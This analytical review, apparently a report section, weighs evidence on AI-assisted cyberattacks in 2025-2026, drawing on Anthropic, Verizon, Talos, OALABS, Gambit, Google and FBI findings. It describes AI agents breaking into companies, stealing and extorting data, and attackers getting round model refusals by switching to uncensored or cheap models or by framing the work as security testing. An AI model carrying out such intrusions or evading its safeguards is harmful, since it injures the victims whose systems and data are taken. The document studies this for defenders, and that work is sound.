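Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the risk score and correlated the grade with the rest of the score. The correlation was r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). In a shorter summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic adds that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now carry out the later stages of an attack for less sophisticated people.

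A weak correlation could arise because Claude narrowed the gap between beginners and experts, but also because the skill grades were inaccurate. Claude itself assigned the grades based on each person's prompts and use of tools, which can be a poor guide to skill. Random errors in the grades would pull the correlation towards zero.

More importantly, the rest of the score doesn't measure what anyone achieved. A beginner can gain points by stating a wish to rob a hospital, using Claude Code and getting a program that looks dangerous, without ever breaking into anything. The study doesn't compare how far skilled and unskilled attackers got, so it can't show whether skill matters less than it used to. Ideally, such a comparison would include attackers with and without a model.

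The selection of accounts could distort the correlation in either direction. Unskilled people with tame requests seldom attract an investigation, so the sample probably has too few people low on both skill and risk, which would weaken the correlation. But skilled people who disguise their requests or avoid Claude altogether may also be missing, which could strengthen it.

Guru and colleagues also report that removing the skill grade left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order and hardly changed the ranking of the others. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the skill grade, but we can learn little from this about skill itself. The grade is only one of several items in a component worth 35 points, and removing a small part of a total usually changes the order little.

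The evidence linking lateral movement to high risk may be circular. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, almost ten points above the overall average, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. However, Guru and colleagues score techniques as well as accounts, and write that activities such as lateral movement carry the highest "per-actor risk weight" in their scoring. If this means that an account gets extra points for lateral movement, the higher average is unsurprising. They removed the skill grade to avoid this kind of circularity, but they don't report doing the same for techniques.

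If many of those 54 accounts belonged to people with little skill, that would support Anthropic's claim that beginners now work inside victims' networks. Guru and colleagues say they saw more low- and mid-skill people using Claude in live operations, but they don't give the numbers, and prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines suggest the opposite.

Their claim that counting techniques is a poor way to judge danger is better supported. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (r = 0.27), and the espionage group GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. They think GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffolding let Claude link the stages of an attack with little human input.

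### What Verizon found in the same data

Verizon's researchers checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques or familiar ones. MITRE keeps a list of known malicious programs and hacking tools and the techniques each one uses. For each of 9,897 observations in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted how many listed programs already used the same technique, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by only one listed program or none, such as tampering with the software that runs before a computer's operating system loads.

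Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far has been to automate and scale up attacks that defenders already know how to detect. This is good evidence that criminals weren't using Claude mainly for attacks that nobody could mount before. It doesn't rule out a large gain for beginners, because an old, well-documented technique can still be too hard for a particular person. But fifty-five existing programs suggest that many beginners could have bought or copied something instead.

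The method could not have found a completely new kind of attack, because Anthropic had already sorted everything into ATT&CK's existing categories. Verizon acknowledges this and explains that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue.

Verizon also compared the requests with its own collection of more than 22,000 data breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a victim's systems, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. Yet only about 16% of breaches started with phishing, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though the company can't tell whether more individuals fell for scams. A constant share is weak evidence either way, because phishing could have become more successful while other kinds of attack grew just as quickly.

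The share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. Neither dataset links a particular request for an exploit to a particular breach, so they can't show whether such requests contributed to the rise. Verizon's data also covers only breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, which leaves out the last months of Anthropic's data, when the accounts were supposedly becoming more dangerous.

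Verizon is less careful in its publicity than in its research. The full report describes the change that defenders need as "Refinement, not revolution", but the press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry". On the report's web page, Verizon also misstates the median of 15 techniques per account in its version of the data as "15%" of attack techniques, a claim with no basis in the study.

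Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to cover what an agent does between techniques, such as choosing its next target without asking anyone. ATT&CK has changed since they used it. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) split defence evasion, the largest tactic in the study's data, into two new tactics. Its October *Updates* (2026) added techniques that involve AI and an entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Anyone who repeats the study with the new version will have to map the original 832 accounts again before comparing results.

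## Prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines

Anthropic's records of banned accounts show what people asked Claude for, but seldom whether the result worked on a victim. Logs from attackers' own machines often show both. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of many such logs and concluded that attackers' existing skill largely determines how much they achieve with AI. Other logs published that summer only partly fit this conclusion, and one set records a man with little apparent skill breaking into at least 14 companies.

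### Why the logs exist and whose survive

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the program using it has to resend the earlier conversation each time. Coding tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor save that conversation on the user's machine, which also lets the user return to an old session. An agent's log includes the commands it ran and their results, such as error messages and rejected passwords, so an investigator can check a model's report of success against them. Talos also recovered files of standing instructions in which attackers had written their aims and preferred ways of working.

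The attackers in Talos' study put their logs online by mistake, as Talos researcher Nick Biasini explains in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a June 2026 report by the research group OALABS (also known as OpenAnalysis), describes an attacker who ran his agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed and copied the attacker's whole working folder. CybersecAsia reports a case in which the agent itself caused the leak by starting a web server in the attacker's working folder, which made API keys, target lists and session logs public.

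These finds mostly miss careful attackers, who are probably more skilled on average than the people who appear in them. They also mostly miss people who used a chatbot on its website, because those conversations stay with the provider. Talos says it collected a "significant corpus" but doesn't give the number of logs or people. It chose its cases to cover the range of what it found, so they show that certain kinds of attacker exist, but not how common each kind is. Talos also gives no count to support its claim that attackers' use of AI is "exploding".

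### Tools their owners couldn't maintain

One operator in Talos' logs wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many devices until it stops responding. The operator already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs that could send the traffic. The operator's questions showed little understanding of programming, but a model still produced a basic working version of the tool.

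Then the devices failed to connect properly, and the program was too big for the server. The operator could describe the symptoms but not repair the code, so they had to return to the model for every change. By then, the model's replies had begun to include questions about what the devices were for, along with repeated objections. Talos thinks the operator might have made money from attacks if the model had fulfilled the requests.

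Another operator knew a lot about bulk email, including how email providers judge senders, but couldn't program well. Over five sessions, a model built and ran a platform for finding out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. The platform sent each address a harmless-looking notice about a privacy policy, with an invisible image that showed when someone opened the email. The operator contributed several of the design ideas but left the programming to the model, sometimes with no more instruction than "u do it".

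The platform's mail failed authentication throughout the period the logs cover. Email providers check a digital signature to confirm that a message comes from the domain it names. Google's figures showed day after day that 0.0% of the platform's messages passed this check, and Gmail began to limit how many it would accept. The platform's own statistics were unreliable. One report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, which the operator recognised as implausible. Much of the model's work was repairing faults caused by its own earlier changes.

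Talos rates this person as an intermediate to advanced mail operator and a novice to intermediate developer, and says that AI significantly expanded what they could do. That seems fair, since the platform existed and sent mail. But the operator's expertise in email only helped them see that something was wrong. Fixing it took a different kind of expertise, which the model supplied unreliably.

### Theft from thousands of strangers

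Poor tools matter less to a thief who attacks thousands of targets and needs only a few attacks to succeed. A French-speaking operator in Talos' study used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a critical flaw in software behind many websites, into an automated system for stealing passwords, API keys and source code. A fix had been available since December 2025, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, which covers another operation that exploited the same flaw. So the system could work only against servers whose owners hadn't updated them.

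The recovered output came from 54 of the 9,180 hosts (machines reachable over the internet) on the operator's target list, or 0.6%. That probably understates the thefts. The operator's files also mention an original list of 90 million web addresses and 286 gigabytes of earlier results, as well as 138 working configurations that a spammer could use to send email through other people's accounts.

Talos found no conversations, only the standing instructions, the tools and their output. The operator had instructed the AI to start at least three to five research agents before writing code for any new service. The resulting programs contained duplicated code, wrong names for vulnerabilities and features that didn't work as advertised. Talos rates the operator as a novice to intermediate developer but an intermediate attacker, able to run large scans and organise the data they collected. Axios mentions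 only the programming skill, which makes the operator seem less experienced than Talos judged.

Gambit Security, the start-up that reported the Mexican government breaches, published research on three unrelated attackers in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes one attacker's operation, called Zerofot, which didn't need a software flaw because it searched the internet for files that people had exposed by accident. Its operator used Codex and Claude Code to build a scanner that downloaded the files, looked for credentials and tried each one on the service it belonged to. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 victims' machines.

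The scanner tested what it found, so these figures are better evidence of success than a count of machines scanned. They don't show how much the operator earned, because the value of a stolen key depends on what it opens and how soon its owner cancels it.

Another of Gambit's cases involved RAGE, a framework that broke into poorly protected servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency. AI appears to have written the framework and many of its accompanying scripts. RAGE also calls a DeepSeek model while it runs, but only to generate advice for the operator on managing the infected machines. In one intrusion, the operator found cloud credentials in an exposed database and used them to search the victim's cloud services for more.

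Talos found clearer evidence of income in a similar mining scheme run by a Turkish speaker. This operator got into file-sharing programs with weak or default passwords, then installed mining software on the machines. At the scheme's peak, 582 miners were connected, and records show payments to the operator's wallet. AI was present throughout the operator's servers. In the recovered conversations, the operator used it for general server administration, such as finding out why a login service had failed. The conversations don't connect AI to creating or deploying the mining tools. The operator also proposed a team of AI workers that would take orders over Telegram, but Talos found no sign that it ever operated.

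In this case, the best evidence of profit comes from a scheme that may not have needed AI. Investigators who find an AI tool on a criminal's server could easily, and mistakenly, attribute the whole crime to it.

### Testers or intruders?

Many people break into computers legally. Some are penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and others take part in bug bounties. Their prompt logs look much like a criminal's, and Talos couldn't always tell the two apart.

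One set of 64 sessions belonged to a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who tested online shops, healthcare sites and other web services. The operator kept spreadsheets of tests, used a test copy of one application, and supplied a report attributed to a security company, which suggests the work was real consultancy. But the operator also tested passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that its address didn't belong to the target.

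The agent ran more than 500 commands for this operator, who knew the usual testing tools but repeatedly asked how to run the code it wrote. When the operator asked for a program to find a working password for a website, the agent wrote one, fixed a memory problem and left it running in the background. The program tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. The model had apparently solved the programming problem, but the program could succeed only if the right password was on its list. A more experienced tester might have given up on that approach sooner.

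A Chinese-speaking operator's agent performed more than 4,200 actions in two very long sessions, many directed at live-camera platforms. It found recordings that anyone could access without an account, some nearly a day long, and built tools to play and save the streams. The operator then tried to take over a server using an alleged new flaw. The server showed signs of crashing, but the agent never gained control and recorded that the attempt had failed. A forum post by the operator would probably have given more prominence to the cameras than to the failed takeover.

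The most capable system in the study was Hephaestus, a toolkit that could take an operation from reconnaissance to lasting access without a human operator. Its builders divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 playbooks for different stages. The toolkit used paid services that supply leaked data, internet scans and threat intelligence. It ran several campaigns over a number of months and compromised multiple victims, mainly in Southeast Asia, though Talos doesn't say how many. Talos describes Hephaestus as a toolkit for red teams, which imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences, and notes that such tools have legitimate uses.

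### How far prior skill limits the result

The clearest comparison in Talos' study is between two people looking for flaws to report. One, who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, gave the model a list of the systems it could test, the kinds of flaw that didn't count and the payment for each level of severity. The model followed a fixed procedure and produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. The other person asked for critical flaws of every kind at once, told the model to use as few tokens (units of text that determine the cost) as possible, and urged it to be creative when the results were disappointing. Talos expects reports from people like this to have little value, since they couldn't answer a follow-up question without the model.

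These cases suggest that skill still matters because someone has to choose a sensible target, define success and notice when the output is wrong. Beginners can now get a tool written, but Talos found that they had trouble improving or updating it. Beginners on the forums complained of roughly the same problem, although the people in the logs had access to agents and got further.

Part of Talos' conclusion may be circular. Talos could judge the TV operator's skill from questions asked along the way, but it seems to have judged some of the advanced users largely by what they built. If it counts people as skilled because they built impressive products, it will inevitably find that skilled people build impressive products. Talos also writes that people can now produce toolkits like Hephaestus by vibe coding and have agents improve them by analysing their logs. If so, a sophisticated toolkit is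 weaker evidence of its builder's skill than it used to be. Anthropic's weak correlation between skill and risk can't resolve this problem either.

The strongest counterexample is the attacker whose logs OALABS recovered. This attacker used Claude for most of the work and Codex for a smaller part. The recovered folder contained over 1,000 agent sessions, along with tools, files and logs from the breaches of at least 14 companies. There were so many sessions that the researchers had Claude write a program to help sort them.

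Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that the agent supplied much of the expertise the attacker seemed to lack. His instructions were often as vague as "recon this". Claude then identified the services a company had exposed, researched publicly known flaws in them, wrote code to exploit those flaws, checked that it had access and collected the data. For each successful break-in, it also wrote a report estimating the stolen data's value in dollars.

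The attacker was unusually careless about hiding his identity. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address while investigating a suspected break-in on one of his own machines. But he wasn't a complete beginner. He seems to have usually stolen working agents, which takes some familiarity with servers. The Claude installation he used had belonged to a web developer whose server was compromised on 2 February 2026, and he had archived copies of other people's installations too.

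The logs don't show that he made any money. He had reached the stage where he needed to find a buyer or frighten a victim into paying. Claude could advise him on this, but success still depended on other people. His case is good evidence that AI can help someone with modest skills break into companies, but weak evidence that it can help them profit from doing so.

His results also conflict less with Talos' than they first appear to. The TV operator and the mail operator needed software that would keep working, so they had to deal with every fault. An opportunistic intruder needs to break into each victim only once and can abandon the companies where that fails. A lack of skill may therefore limit criminals more when they have to run a service than when they look for easy targets. Researchers could test this with a few more sets of logs as complete as this one, especially if the logs included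 companies the attacker tried and failed to enter.

### A ransomware operator asks what matters

In Gambit's third case, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026, after already gaining access. Gambit linked the same person to two earlier compromises and thinks, with medium confidence, that the operator worked with The Gentlemen, a ransomware affiliate programme. The victims included an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, food services and manufacturing.

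The operator used Claude to make sense of unfamiliar networks. Claude identified the servers that managed logins, files and backups, and examined the databases behind business applications. When the operator asked which of one victim's databases mattered most, Claude ranked the live production database and the store of client documents highest. It later made compressed copies of databases on two servers, transferred one copy to the operator's machine and deleted that copy from the victim's server.

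An experienced intruder could have done all this without a model, but working out how an unfamiliar company stores its business records takes time. The benefit is mostly what Anthropic calls depth. Few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had sought this kind of help inside a network. One operator can't overturn that finding, but the case shows that models can be useful well after the break-in.

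Claude's mistakes could also have exposed the operator. At the Australian utility, its attempts to change the firewall's settings failed, so it downloaded the configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version. The firewall then became unreachable. Elsewhere, Claude left descriptions and labels that could have alerted the victim to the ongoing attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the agent also failed to meet some of its objectives in a separate Gambit study of attacks on ten victims in April and May.

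### Where refusals stopped or delayed the work

Talos also concluded that safeguards gave little protection, whichever model or platform the attackers used, though some refusals in its cases had some effect. The objections to the TV operator's requests came after the model had written the basic tool, but they made each repair a struggle because the operator couldn't do it by hand. They would have hindered a better programmer much less. The Brazilian tester's model refused to run one exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and declined to make a fake personnel form for collecting passwords. In the unfocused bug hunter's case, a model often would not test anything without proof of permission.

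A Spanish-speaking attacker who targeted small applications inside Telegram lost a lot of time to refusals before switching to an uncensored model, after which the work went quickly. The agent copied a database of over 1,300 users from at least one application and prepared a cryptocurrency withdrawal. In one of the ransomware operator's intrusions, Claude stopped after identifying the target as a live system whose owner hadn't clearly given permission, but this too only delayed the work.

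In the OALABS logs, Claude produced nine policy violation notices and Codex one. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Codex turned down several requests, including one to scan live targets without authorisation and one to display an API key, so the ten notices don't cover every refusal. They also don't give a reliable rate per session, because OALABS gives the same figure, over 1,000, for all the sessions it recovered and for the attacker's alone, although the files included the web developer's earlier, innocent work.

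Most of the notices appeared when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data, which a legitimate security tester would have little reason to ask. He still eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling access. But the timing suggests that criminal intent is easier for models to detect at the end of an attack than at the beginning, when attackers and legitimate testers make the same requests.

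Recovered logs probably make safeguards look weaker than they are. Someone who gives up after a refusal has no stolen files to leave on an open server, and researchers are less likely to notice them. Talos may also have counted some cases as safeguard failures when the model was helping testers who really did have permission. Biasini advised companies in Axios to distrust the models' safeguards and build their own protections. The advice is sensible, but it also benefits his company, which sells such protections.

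The OALABS researchers reached a similar view of the safeguards but oppose making them stricter. Claude blocked some of their own requests while they were building the program to analyse the attacker's logs. They argue that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to less restrictive models. The models in the logs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least one generation old in June 2026, so the attacker's experience is a poor guide to how often newer models would have refused him.

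## Organised groups using AI agents in 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state group, GTG-1002, had used Claude as an agent for espionage. People chose the targets, and the AI then followed a script to map the victims' systems, exploit flaws, move through the networks and analyse what it found, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*. Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against such attacks, called Anthropic's report a landmark, but independent researchers disputed it for lack of technical evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this method had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

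The September report is easier to check than the first one. It lists internet addresses and Telegram groups that the attackers used, which other investigators can compare with their own records. But it doesn't name the victims, and outsiders still can't read the attackers' conversations with Claude.

### From harvested credentials to extortion

Anthropic suspects that several of the criminals in its report are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. The suspects used different tools, but Anthropic connects them through their similar methods and aims. If the connection is right, they belonged to an established criminal business that already knew how to make money from stolen data, unlike the attacker whose logs OALABS recovered.

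The affiliates breached most of their victims with stolen credentials. One French speaker used ten cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Software sent the ones that worked to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. A second system collected access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this person began with credentials from these two systems.

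The affiliate used an existing program to search code for forgotten passwords, a task that doesn't require a language model. As in the firewall attacks, models probably helped more after the first login. The affiliates often gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving a certain kind of data. The agent then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and repeated the process until it had finished. Anthropic says the person in charge may very often not have understood the systems involved.

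In one case, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, an affiliate broke into a cloud software provider and stole the data of about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 40 organisations. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

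These times are hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how long similar thefts take without AI. An experienced intruder with the right token might also take over a cloud account in an afternoon. The number of token sets isn't a good measure of labour either, since they came from the provider's own store of active logins and the total depends mostly on how many were kept there. The agents' share of the work is more informative, because without them a person working alone would have had to sleep at some point in those 34 hours, and a team would have had to split the money.

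The affiliates then used the data for extortion. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They told an energy company that they could control the electric car chargers in its customers' homes, a claim Anthropic doesn't confirm. When the victim was a software provider, they often threatened to leak its customers' data as well as its own.

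The attackers also had other sources of income. The French speaker ran a shop for stolen payment card records at a web address that imitated the French national police's. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he broke into and extorted. Some affiliates also saved money by running their attacks on AI keys stolen from victims, in one case for about three weeks. Anthropic doesn't report how much anyone paid in ransom.

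Across its cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. For the French speaker, choosing a target may have meant little more than picking from a list of working credentials. Extortion involved more human decisions, such as how much to demand and whether to carry out a threat.

### A hacktivist with 42 targets

One of the most productive attackers in Anthropic's report seems to have worked alone and for political reasons. In spring 2026, a French speaker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, as well as companies that supplied them with software. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

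The hacktivist built a framework in which one agent managed several others. Some explored a target from the outside, some continued after a successful login, and some looked for flaws in program code. The framework also checked findings from different AI models, which was sensible because the attackers in Talos' logs often received false reports of success.

The hacktivist breached at least 14 of the 42 organisations they kept track of, a success rate of at least a third, though they may never have seriously attacked some of the 42. No total number of targets is available for the OALABS attacker.

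The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including lists of party donors and members, a mailbox with 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. About 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also altered one media outlet's website to collect details of thousands of visitors' browsers, apparently to find the editors' accounts.

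Some of this work was technically demanding. The hacktivist got into several websites by exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that many websites run on. In one session, Claude helped to write and debug the attack and set up a test environment for it. The attack worked on at least four victims. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, but this one is close to an exception because defenders could not have fixed the undocumented flaw in advance.

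The hacktivist also built a search engine for exposing people. It combined the stolen files with older leaks into tens of millions of entries, including national health identifiers. Anonymous sites on the dark web let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Building such a service is ordinary software engineering, which models do well, and it harmed the people in the files more than the break-ins alone would have.

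Anthropic argues from this case that AI turns low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers, but it says little about what this person could do before. The hacktivist built a custom program for finding exposed keys and a system for spreading requests across them, which suggests some technical experience, unless Claude supplied that too. The hacktivist seems to have made the political choices, such as whom to attack and what to publish, rather than leaving them to the agents.

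### A campaign built in under six hours

According to Google's researchers, a criminal group using AI agents planned, built and ran a mass credential theft campaign in less than six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the group as TeamPCP.

According to CyberInsider, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used an AI coding chatbot there, along with a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. Agents searched other organisations' systems for weaknesses and collected credentials. They handled errors and changed IP addresses without waiting for a person. The campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. Because the traffic came from a legitimate company's servers, defenders could easily have mistaken it for normal activity.

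People had made many of the decisions before the campaign began, and the agents could work for hours without supervision because they had prepared instructions to follow. The six hours also don't include the time TeamPCP spent gaining experience. The group had been tampering with widely used open-source software since March 2026 and had developed several malicious programs of its own. The campaign is good evidence that AI makes an experienced group faster, but it provides almost no evidence about beginners.

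Google similarly said that the campaign's techniques weren't new, but that its speed and independence made it significant. Beginners may still benefit indirectly, because TeamPCP's malware is publicly available and Google expects others to imitate the group's methods.

### A zero-day that may never have reached a victim

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day attack program that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. The program bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems, and several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once.

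Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the program that exploited it. The code contained long explanatory comments like those in tutorials, a neat textbook layout, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google didn't think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the program but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Someone could have found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a chatbot to write the program. Google also argues that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw. The developer had built an unjustified exception into the login check, so nothing crashed and ordinary testing tools were likely to miss it. A model can notice that the exception contradicts the purpose of the code, but a careful human reader can notice this too.

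An attacker also needed a valid username and password to exploit the zero-day flaw. Criminals can buy those cheaply, so this requirement would have limited the campaign without preventing it. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the program. There are no known victims.

Even so, the case goes beyond anything Hughes and colleagues found on the forums up to the end of 2025. They saw no credible account of a model finding a new flaw. The hacktivist's WordPress attack is stronger evidence in one respect, because it worked on real victims. It is unclear in both cases whether a person or a model first noticed the flaw. The people involved decided what to do with it, and the criminals in Google's case had gone as far as organising a joint campaign.

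### The first "fully automated" attack

As of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use a system that found new flaws and exploited them against real targets without human help. In its next report, on 16 November, Google said that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main finding was that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). Their system, exploit_agent, succeeded on its own but left plenty of evidence. Google thinks such tools sacrifice stealth for speed.

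The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because an attack can be fully automated and still use only known flaws. It's less clear that this was the first fully automated attack. Anthropic had already described groups of agents that explored, broke into and stole from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal human input. Whether those attacks count as fully automated depends on how much human involvement the term allows. Somebody has to build or install the system and give it a purpose, so the term can only describe what happens afterwards.

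Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short notice published the same day, presents the findings together with the company's own AI security product. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with words such as "first" and "threshold", though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

More automation doesn't always mean more harm. Anthropic says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated. In its view, agents mainly lower the cost of an attack and leave the possible reward about the same. That makes it profitable to attack victims who were once not worth the effort, so total damage could grow through many small thefts even if no single attack becomes worse.

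### Artex and the rise in autumn 2026

Most of the groups described so far built at least some of their own scaffolding, but by autumn attackers could download it ready-made. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and were originally made for red teams. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen the rise since September, across several sectors. Artex got the most attention, but the NCSC named five other frameworks, including PentAGI, which the hacktivist and GTG-50020 had used or adapted.

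The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains how Artex works. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and run them with little further human input. Artex has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one from another provider. It first appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August.

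*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex's developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for the crimes. He withdrew the program from GitHub in October, but copies and a paid version remained available. ThreatRoundup, a site that summarises security news, cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it shows that the withdrawal did little to stop the tool from spreading.

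Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' copies of Artex, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The FBI says attackers like the low cost of these models, which showed no noticeable safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing. Criminals elsewhere pay rising prices for stolen access to leading models, but a cheap model with good scaffolding seems to be enough for many break-ins. Much of the activity therefore probably doesn't appear in American developers' records.

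#### What Artex users have achieved

Some intrusions with Artex took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. The FBI describes a financially motivated campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Artex was particularly good at finding systems that companies often protect less carefully than their main websites, such as supplier portals and old services.

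Another campaign affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of companies' data. The alert on the FBI's website says that this compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. A copy of the alert in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins to those accounts, and those attempts could all have failed. Until the FBI explains the two versions, 2,250 is not a reliable count of victims.

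The FBI reports that a victim's security software blocked Artex's attempts to move to the servers that manage the network's logins. Agents had also checked which machines lacked such software. As in Trend Micro's Mexican cases, getting in was often easier than moving around the network afterwards.

#### Old weaknesses and noisy attacks

The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new. A typical attacker could also already get the hacking tools they used. The agents' advantage is that they work quickly and cheaply, search exhaustively and adjust as soon as something fails. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave agents or people a foothold from which to continue.

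The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets. This is plausible, since a user only has to state a goal. But the South Korean and ConnectWise campaigns don't prove it, because a skilled group would also want a tool that saves labour.

The agents work fast but generate a lot of suspicious traffic. The NCSC says this makes them easy to detect for now, though later frameworks may be quieter. Defenders also have to respond quickly once they detect an attack. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants companies to let software cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected systems immediately, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. If an attack takes less than three hours, waiting for a manager's approval could use up much of that time.

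The noise may also explain part of the "marked rise". Investigators usually have trouble telling whether an intruder used AI, but Artex sometimes puts its own name in its web traffic and files. They may now identify some attacks as AI attacks that they would have taken for ordinary scanning in 2025. This probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because so many people have installed Artex, but it makes comparisons with earlier periods unreliable.

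On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning from Artex to similar frameworks in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI; *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order requires the term. The FBI named no victims or attackers and announced no arrests. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

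### The attack on the European Commission

The best-known incident linked to Artex is an attack on the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission detected it on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico reported it. Martin (2026) writes in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that personnel systems, including those for payroll, leave and medical reimbursements, were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days.

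The evidence that the attackers used AI is stronger than the evidence that they used Artex. The Commission's spokesperson said publicly that the attackers had used AI tools, but didn't name them. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, had identified Artex. CERT-EU was in a good position to know, and the timing fits Artex's spread that autumn, but neither CERT-EU nor the Commission has published the technical evidence.

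The length of the disruption is a poor measure of what the agents achieved, because at least part of it probably came from the Commission taking several applications offline as a precaution. The Commission notified the people affected but found no evidence of a data breach involving its staff as a whole.

It is also unclear whether the attack on the Commission was a crime for profit. The Commission knew of no ransom demand, and *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the attacker was unknown. Both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex, so identifying the tool does little to identify the attacker. It also doesn't show whether the attacker deliberately chose the Commission or followed up a weakness that an agent had found.

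## Counts of AI-assisted attacks and claims that failed

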